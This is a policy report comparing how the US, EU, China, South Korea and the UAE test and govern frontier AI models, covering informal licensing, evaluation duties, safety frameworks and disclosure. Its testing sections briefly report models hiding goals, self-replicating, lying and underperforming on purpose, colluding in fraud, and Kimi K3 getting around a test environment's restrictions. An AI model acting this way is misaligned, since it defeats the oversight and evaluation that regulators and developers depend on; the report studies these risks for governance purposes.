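The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now informally licenses AI models. In its view, officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. According to the think tank, the export controls on Anthropic's models show other developers what could happen if they refuse a request.

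The sequence of events supports this reading. Two weeks after Anthropic lost control over who could use its models, OpenAI accepted a restriction that Altman said was "not our preferred long term model". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the export controls, spoke to Altman two days before the planned launch. Sources quoted by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick warned him not to release the model to the public without approval from government agencies. Axios's source described the call more mildly, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. In both accounts, Lutnick expected approval to come before release.

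When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the June order's clause on mandatory licensing. OpenAI also said it had run its limited preview at the government's request.

Some of the evidence favours the government. According to Axios' source, OpenAI began working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. A company may also have its own reasons to hold back a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The delay was short, about as long as Altman had predicted.

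The licensing clause protects developers less than the official's reply suggests. It does not stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves those powers. The export controls on Anthropic were therefore consistent with the wording of the order, even if they made it less voluntary in practice.

Developers may also have commercial reasons to take part. The newsletter writer hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the government helps choose which organisations get a model early, which makes participation valuable to a company that wants those customers. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer also has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. Many voluntary schemes have incentives like these, and they do not amount to compulsion, but they make it harder to treat participation as evidence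 that a company was free to refuse.

A clearer test would be a case in which a developer declined a request, released a comparable model anyway and suffered no retaliation. Without such a case, compliance can be called voluntary only in the legal sense, because companies may still be under pressure to agree. The events of June and July suggest that refusing would have been risky for the developer of a model with abilities close to those of Mythos. There is much less evidence of pressure over weaker models, so it goes too far to claim that Washington licenses frontier AI in general.

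The informality has disadvantages for developers as well as the public. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. A company that agrees to a request gets none of these, and may have no formal decision to challenge in court.

### Objections about legal basis, secrecy and speed

The legal objection is that Congress has never given the president explicit authority over the release of AI models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that one official could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one without having to explain the decision. Its hypothetical example is an administration that gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Since February, the Defense Department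 has also been in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it wants to designate a "supply chain risk". This makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that security was the only motive for the export controls.

Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. If the exact test questions were public, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the government. Neither reason applies to a document that explains who may ask for a review, how long it lasts and who decides. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology.

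Trump also raised the objection about speed. On 21 May he called off the signing of an earlier draft because it "could dull America’s edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. That draft provided for a 90-day review, which The Next Web describes as mandatory but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as voluntary. It is therefore unclear how much the final order weakened the draft beyond shortening the review. Developers compete with one another and with increasingly capable Chinese open-source models, so every week of review sets them back.

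The Congressional Research Service warns that the time allowed for review may be too short to identify risks, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if officials define covered models narrowly. It also warns that agencies that collect sensitive details about the most capable models become attractive targets for spies.

### Proposals to strengthen the scheme

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed proposal for changing the scheme without a new statute. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors, while government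 agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

The centres would be less independent of the government. They work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong. They could still catch technical errors, but would find it hard to resist political pressure over a particular company. The federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and resources, which is a problem when the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

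It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and partly address concerns about favouritism, since a rejected hospital network or electricity company could compare itself with the organisations that officials accepted.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, which courts could review and Congress could override. This would settle the question of legal authority by creating the compulsory power that the June order disclaims. Supporters of light regulation will dislike that, but rather than get a phone call from a cabinet secretary, a company in OpenAI's position might prefer a power with written limits.

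Money is also a constraint. The order relies on funds that Congress has already provided, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear which resources will support technical work such as developing the benchmark. Each of these proposals would need more skilled testers, and the NSA, CAISI and the developers all compete to hire them.

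## Testing duties in the EU, China, South Korea and the UAE

The EU and South Korea require developers of the largest models to assess their risks, and China requires providers to test generative AI services before offering them to the public. The UAE has no testing duty for frontier developers, although G42 tests its own models under company policy. Of the four, only China requires government clearance before launch. Its tests mostly concern the content a service produces and cover very little about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

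### The evaluation duty in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and document the results. The Act does not list specific tests or set a pass mark. The Code of Practice fills much of this gap for the companies that have signed it.

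METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the code (METR, 2025). The framework's risk assessment follows the code's order of identification, analysis and acceptance.

In the identification step, a signatory lists the systemic risks its model could pose. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the list always includes four specified risks: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The signatory identifies any others through a structured process that considers the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the tools and access it has).

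Most of the testing happens during analysis. The signatory evaluates the model, works out how each kind of harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Testers must put at least as much effort into bringing out the model's full abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They also check whether the safeguards work.

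In the acceptance step, the signatory defines risk tiers in advance and decides which are acceptable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For example, a company might set one cyber tier at breaking into an ordinary office network unaided and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended power grid. If its model has reached only the lower tier, the company knows to watch for the higher one next. Without this rule, a company could define only tiers its model had already passed, and no later result would count as a warning.

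The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) adds that signatories must explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model.

A signatory may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a bad test result should stop a launch until the company has added enough safeguards. But the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the model exceeds that level. The AI Office doesn't approve the decision beforehand. It receives a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version. After release, signatories must monitor their models and update their assessments when something important changes.

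### Outside evaluators and the AI Office

The code also requires signatories to bring in qualified evaluators from outside the company for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that its model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- It searched early and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

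Evaluators need expertise in the field, secure working practices and an agreement to protect trade secrets. The company must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. Their reports go to the AI Office with the company's own.

These rules are stricter than anything in California's SB 53. Their main weakness is that the company chooses the evaluator and normally pays for the work. An evaluator that hopes to be hired for the next model may be reluctant to report serious problems. Companies could also often use the exception for those that search for an evaluator and fail to find one, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons, and developers all want them at about the same time.

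The AI Office can test models itself when a provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office can demand access through the provider's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

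The AI Office does not have to test each new model, so its testing power is more like an inspector's than a pre-release review. It goes further than the American scheme in one respect, because the provider cannot refuse. Its effectiveness will depend on the Office's technical staff and contractors. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with tasks that included evaluating the code's four specified risks, a small sum compared with what leading developers spend on a single model.

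### China's security assessment and filing

*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) argues that CAISI's testing agreements resemble China's existing security assessment and filing under the 2023 Interim Measures. In both countries, the government sees a model before the public does. Carvao also notes that the purposes differ greatly, since China's system is closely tied to information control. The test questions reflect this difference.

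They come from the technical document on basic security requirements that TC260 published in 2024. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information;
- discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex or health;
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
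- violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate or unreliable output in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests its model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. The third bank prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses anything that sounds political.

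The provider can run the tests itself or, as AsiaOne also reports, hire an outside assessor. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials can put their own questions to the service before accepting the filing. The regulator publishes information about accepted filings in batches, such as the one for September and October 2025 recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025). These notices identify services and providers but don't give test scores.

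In China, a bad test result can stop a launch. Baidu was still waiting for approval to release its chatbot Ernie when the newsletter *AISN #15* described the new rules in 2023, and it opened Ernie to the public at the end of that August. Of the five governments, China therefore has the firmest control over when a public service begins. This control does not extend to models used only inside a laboratory, and the measures do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to download.

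Passing these tests is weak evidence about frontier dangers. The 31 risks do not include hacking ability, help with biological weapons or evasion of human control, although a question about making explosives might come under terrorism. The tests also examine the service with its filters and refusals in place, not the underlying model. Most of the questions need only a written answer, but testing for autonomous hacking or self-replication requires giving the model tools and letting it act over many steps.

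The pass marks also fit the tests' purpose. With a 90% threshold, a provider can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. A regulator might tolerate that rate for mildly discriminatory jokes, but the same threshold would be reckless for instructions on growing a pathogen.

In its 2024 requirements, TC260 urges providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of models for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test questions or pass marks for these risks.

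### The state-led benchmark of July 2026

In July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also invited companies and experts to help build a common benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre said existing frameworks no longer met the needs of safety governance. The benchmark would measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Under human oversight, automated tools would feed models many unusual inputs to look for invented facts, data leaks and ways around refusals.

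The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's 2024 annex has the same numbers, so the benchmark probably uses its list. If so, it would make existing tests more uniform and harder to game but would not extend them to frontier dangers. The resistance tests would still be useful, because a model whose refusals are easy to bypass is more dangerous, whatever information it contains. Chen describes the platform as support for industrial compliance and mentions no rule that would make a model's release depend on its score.

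Some state-linked tests in China do cover a frontier danger. Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the second version of TC260's framework called for an AI safety assessment system, but the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere, including China. That may be one reason Beijing has set pass marks for content but not for dangerous capabilities.

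### The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework

The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote the testing framework that most resembles Western frontier safety policies. The framework is voluntary, and neither organisation can stop a company from releasing a model.

The framework, now in its second version, has six stages: risk identification, threshold setting, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. It relies mainly on two kinds of threshold. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines are early warnings tied to concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

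Assessors place the lines by looking at the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For instance, skill at finding software flaws poses less risk in a monitored service for vetted security companies than in a model that any criminal can download. The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. Green means routine release with monitoring, yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending deployment, development or both.

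This is close to the EU code's sequence of identification, analysis and acceptance, and the dangers covered are similar. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version's red lines cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. This is the strongest Chinese evidence for convergence on testing, but it comes from researchers.

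### What the published tests found

Shanghai AI Lab first applied the framework to 18 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line.

| Risk area | What the testers examined | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
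| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model hides a goal of its own while appearing to comply | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines and running there without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion | Shifting opinions through dialogue | Most yellow |
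| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge and correcting laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The result for AI research is narrower than its name suggests, because testing whether a model conceals its goals does not measure how much the model could speed up the development of other AI systems. The lab also said that it would need more detailed study of how an attack might unfold before making a firmer claim about biology and chemistry.

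A second round of testing, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. It updated five of the areas but not biology and chemistry. In the hacking challenges, models solved easy and moderate tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered after an error. The testers also expanded their benchmark for attacks carried out from start to finish to 32 simulated environments.

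In the deception experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its further training data was bad. A customer who fine-tunes a model on carelessly collected data could therefore make it dishonest without meaning to, even if it had tested well at release. This matters for any law built around a release test.

All the models in both rounds were already available, so the tests could not have affected their release. The second round ended on 31 January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos, so its account of what models can't do in a cyberattack doesn't reliably describe the frontier at the end of the year.

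Concordia AI has more recent data from its risk monitoring platform. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the platform began by tracking 15 developers across cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. One argument for the platform was that developers' own assessments are not standardised or independently checked. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, which is much more worrying than the lab's first round of results.

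One of the more worrying results for a Chinese model came from a foreign government's testing. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a testing environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne.

### Testing a model before publishing its weights

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which changes which tests are useful. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, published a companion framework for such releases, which is also voluntary.

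Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most harmful version of a model that someone else could make. Before release, testers should retrain the model for harmful purposes, edit its weights and remove its refusals, then measure what it can do. Testing through a chat window gives only a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. Tse and colleagues also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights, and new tests whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes materially.

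The framework sets a lower warning level for open models than for closed ones because the developer can't add monitoring later or withdraw the model. The amount of testing also depends on how a new release compares with what people can already get elsewhere. A model well behind the best closed ones needs only a simple evaluation, while one that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. This is sensible for a single release, but according to the framework, a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

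The release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese developer Z.AI in August 2026 is the example of how this works in practice. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing safety evaluations that no law required. This account comes from Z.AI, which helped write the framework, so it deserves some caution.

The companion framework omits loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does. This is arguable, because if a downloaded model began to copy itself, its developer could not stop it by suspending an account or switching off a server.

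### South Korea

In South Korea, developers assess the risks of any of their models that meet the decree's three conditions and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The AI Basic Act does not set a pass mark or require an outside evaluator.

The act also does not require the ministry to review the results before launch. A developer that found a serious danger would have to mitigate it, and the ministry could order corrections if it did not, but a bad result does not automatically stop a release. The ministry's notice on carrying out the duties, still a draft in August 2026, could make the methods more specific. The duty may have applied to few or no models so far, because the government believed in 2025 that none had reached the compute threshold.

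South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded body, and formed a consortium with 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies at its launch. The act gives the institute a legal basis for analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries and helping developers meet their safety duties. The institute has no power to approve or block a model.

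Much of the institute's influence may come through joint work abroad. South Korea, the United States and the EU were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, but China and the UAE were not. The network has since been renamed to refer to measurement and evaluation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that its members have carried out joint tests. In 2026 the network also published areas of consensus on automated evaluations. Korean officials could write methods from this work into the ministry's notice.

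Korean companies also have their own policies. METR counts the internet company Naver among the developers that have set conditions for halting deployment and a timetable for evaluations. Naver's framework is more explicit about frontier dangers than the statute, covering loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons.

### G42 and the UAE

G42 starts with a check that takes little effort, running public and in-house benchmarks related to biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. If its model scores below an outside model that evaluators have already found to be clearly under the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also under the threshold.

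If this check can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 tests in more depth. Its testers use better prompts, further training and software tools to draw out what the model can do and overcome refusals. They may also test in Arabic or Hindi when a model is built for those languages. This is valuable because safeguards developed mainly in English can be weaker in other languages.

G42's biological threshold, as METR quotes it, covers a model that would enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, or that would help design new weapons that could do much more damage. Reaching a threshold triggers stronger deployment safeguards, which limit what users can do with the model, and stronger security for its weights. If G42 cannot put the necessary safeguards in place, its policy is to restrict deployment or pause further development.

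The initial shortcut is reasonable for a company whose models are behind the frontier, and it saves expensive work. But a model can do worse than another on a general benchmark and still be better at one dangerous task, particularly if its developer has trained it on specialised biological data. The comparison also depends on the quality of the other model's earlier evaluation, which G42 may not be able to check.

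G42 conducts the tests, judges the results and decides how to respond. No published UAE rule assigns a state body to test frontier models before release, and no state body is known to do so. Officials may see G42's results informally through the company's close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, but that would not amount to a public testing regime or cover other developers.

### One model in five places

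Suppose a company has trained a closed model with 2×10^26 FLOP that is unusually good at hacking, and wants to offer it to the public in all five places. (Few real models would go through this. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer theirs in mainland China.)

| Place | Who tests | For what | Who sees the results | Does a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Government, if the developer agrees | Mainly cyber; CAISI also tests for weapons risks | Government and developer | Not under the voluntary scheme |
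| European Union, for code signatories | Developer and outside evaluators | Four specified risks and any others identified | AI Office | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| China | Provider or an assessor it hires; regulator can check | Mostly content | Regulator | Yes, because the service needs an accepted filing |
| South Korea | Developer | Risks the developer identifies | Ministry | Not automatically |
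| United Arab Emirates | Nobody by law; G42 tests its own models | Biology and cyber, at G42 | G42 | Only under G42's policy |

The company would probably begin with the EU assessment, as it is the most demanding on frontier dangers. It could reuse most of that work in South Korea, submitting the same hacking and weapons tests with added analysis of any local risks. It could also give its results to CAISI, whose testers might then spend their limited time on what those results don't cover. The company could not count on US testing to provide much it could use abroad. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a European regulator might learn that a model qualified as a covered frontier model without learning what it had done to qualify.

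A provider would need to run a separate set of tests for its filing in China, and the results would be of almost no use to the other four governments. A European report on biological risk, however good, would not help the provider show that its chatbot handles questions about Chinese history as China's regulator expects.

The Chinese launch could even make the other results less useful, because the company might fine-tune a separate version of its model to pass the content tests. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A careful developer would repeat at least some of its dangerous-capability tests on the Chinese version, although China's filing rules don't require it.

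The UAE government would not require the company to undergo any tests. An Emirati customer could ask for the European report as a condition of purchase, which would let a country without its own testers benefit from someone else's with little effort. G42's shortcut already relies on other people's evaluations in much the same way.

Even when two governments want to know the same thing, one can use the other's test result only if it covers the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off and a comparable effort to draw out its abilities. For example, a refusal rate from the public version does not show what the model can do without safeguards, which is what CAISI wants to know. None of the five jurisdictions has a rule requiring it to accept another's test results, so the official who receives them decides whether to use them.

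A report by the China-based World Internet Conference, co-led by a Cambridge researcher, recommends coordinating evaluations so that they produce evidence other countries can compare and review. It assessed 24 countries, using data up to 31 August 2026, and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. It also calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, when the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. The EU code already commits its signatories to roughly this, but China's binding rules do not require it.

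## Written safety plans and public disclosure

California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice give their full framework to the AI Office and may need to publish only a summary. Developers in South Korea report to a ministry. DeepSeek in China and G42 in the UAE have published similar documents, though no law in either country requires it.

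### From company practice to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are not enforceable. Each company promised that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. According to the UK government, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.

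Four more companies joined later. The official list, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last changed in February 2025. All 20 signatories except Cohere, which is Canadian, come from the five jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 | Had published a framework by December 2025, on METR's count |
|---|---|---|---|
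| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | All except IBM and Inflection AI |
| China | Zhipu (now Z.AI) | MiniMax, 01.AI | None |
| European Union | Mistral AI | None | None |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None | Naver |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None | G42 |

Signatures are therefore more widespread than written safety plans. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, never signed.

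### What California and New York require

SB 53 turned much of the Seoul promise into law. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the central provision, which requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company.

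The law requires developers to describe each approach but sets no standard for how good it must be. For example, CSIS points out that developers need only disclose whether they use outside assessment. The legislature seems to have understood this limit. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, it wrote that it wanted more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

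Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers' reports must cover basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include this information in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

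Some information stays out of public view. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can usually tell that something is missing. Developers must also keep the full text for five years, which lets investigators look for the missing information later.

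New York's amended act copies this structure. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so New York, like California, now mainly regulates what developers write and whether they follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law built on frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

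### What the EU and South Korea require

The EU code requires more detail than SB 53. A signatory's framework must set out its risk tiers, explain which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company expects to have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. The company sends the Office the unredacted framework, normally within five business days of confirming it, and a separate report on each model.

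The public may see much less than the regulator, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR (2025) shortens this condition to "as necessary" in its sample framework. The European regulator therefore sees more than California's, although the public has a weaker claim to disclosure in Europe. In practice, Europeans can read what companies publish online to comply with SB 53.

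South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require developers to publish the risk-management results they send to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree requires the main points of a risk-management plan to be posted online, but only for high-impact uses such as lending.

| Measure | What the developer writes | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, report on each new model | Summaries of internal-use risks | Both documents, with redactions |
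| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California |
| EU, Code of Practice | Framework, report on each model | Both documents in full | Summaries where necessary |
| South Korea, safety duties | Results of risk management | The results | No duty to publish |

A single document can satisfy more than one of these laws. METR revised its sample framework in November 2025 to draw on SB 53 as well as the EU code, and marked which passages came from each. Their requirements overlap enough that a company selling in both markets can do most of the writing once.

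### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can compare a framework with a published model report, but usually only employees know whether the company ran the tests properly. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who tell the state, federal authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

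The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who found a falsified safety test might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking.

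CSIS finds no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act, although New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects more people, covering contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since late 2025.

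### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. The policy covers open-weight releases and models that DeepSeek offers through its website or to software developers. It concerns four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

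These are almost exactly the four specified risks in the EU code, and the wording is similar too. DeepSeek's definition of loss of control, quoted in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), lists self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI models autonomously. The EU code lists the same seven items in the same order. DeepSeek was not among the code's first signatories, but it clearly borrowed from the code or a text based on it.

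DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, separately for each danger, by comparing it with other companies' models:

- L1 means that the model's risk is below that of the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer it as a service and publish its weights.
- L2 means that the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is still behind the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must check it against red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider releasing it in stages and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
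- L3 means that the model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a documented safety margin before the red line.

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its online service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not publish them.

One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors do. If another company publishes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, the reference point rises, and a DeepSeek model in L2 could drop to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek says it will record both the marginal and the cumulative risk a model adds, which may help address the build-up of small increases that the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework warns about.

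The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that they come from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee invites outside experts when necessary. Several departments therefore have a say, but the committee has no permanent independent member. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

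DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, give the reasons for release, and summarise the assessment results, including those of outside evaluators. SB 53 requires similar information in a transparency report.

DeepSeek had already commissioned one outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee beforehand. These are good terms for a developer-funded study. However, Concordia AI published it in late November. If "0813" in the model's name is its release date, as with earlier DeepSeek models, the model had already been out for more than three months.

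Other Chinese companies are making similar decisions. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments more than two years earlier, but its decision seems to have had less to do with them than with M4's hacking abilities, which included attacks on the company's own systems.

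### G42's framework and the elements that recur

METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. The framework of G42, an Emirati company, contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. On paper, it is therefore as complete as the most complete American frameworks, though it covers only two dangers. An internal board of senior staff oversees it. Naver's framework has five of the nine elements and lacks capability thresholds.

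| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

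Every company promises to apply safeguards and update its safety framework, which are the easiest commitments to make, but a third set no condition under which they would stop developing a model. Eleven of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, while only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation.

CSIS finds similar agreement among governments. All nine texts it compared include four measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS calls this an emerging global baseline, but six of the texts are American state bills, and the other three are Anthropic's proposal for legislators, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. The sample includes no Chinese, Korean or Emirati law, so it supports the claim of convergence mainly for the United States and the EU. METR's sample also lacks Chinese companies, a gap that DeepSeek's policy begins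 to fill.

### Can companies weaken their own standards?

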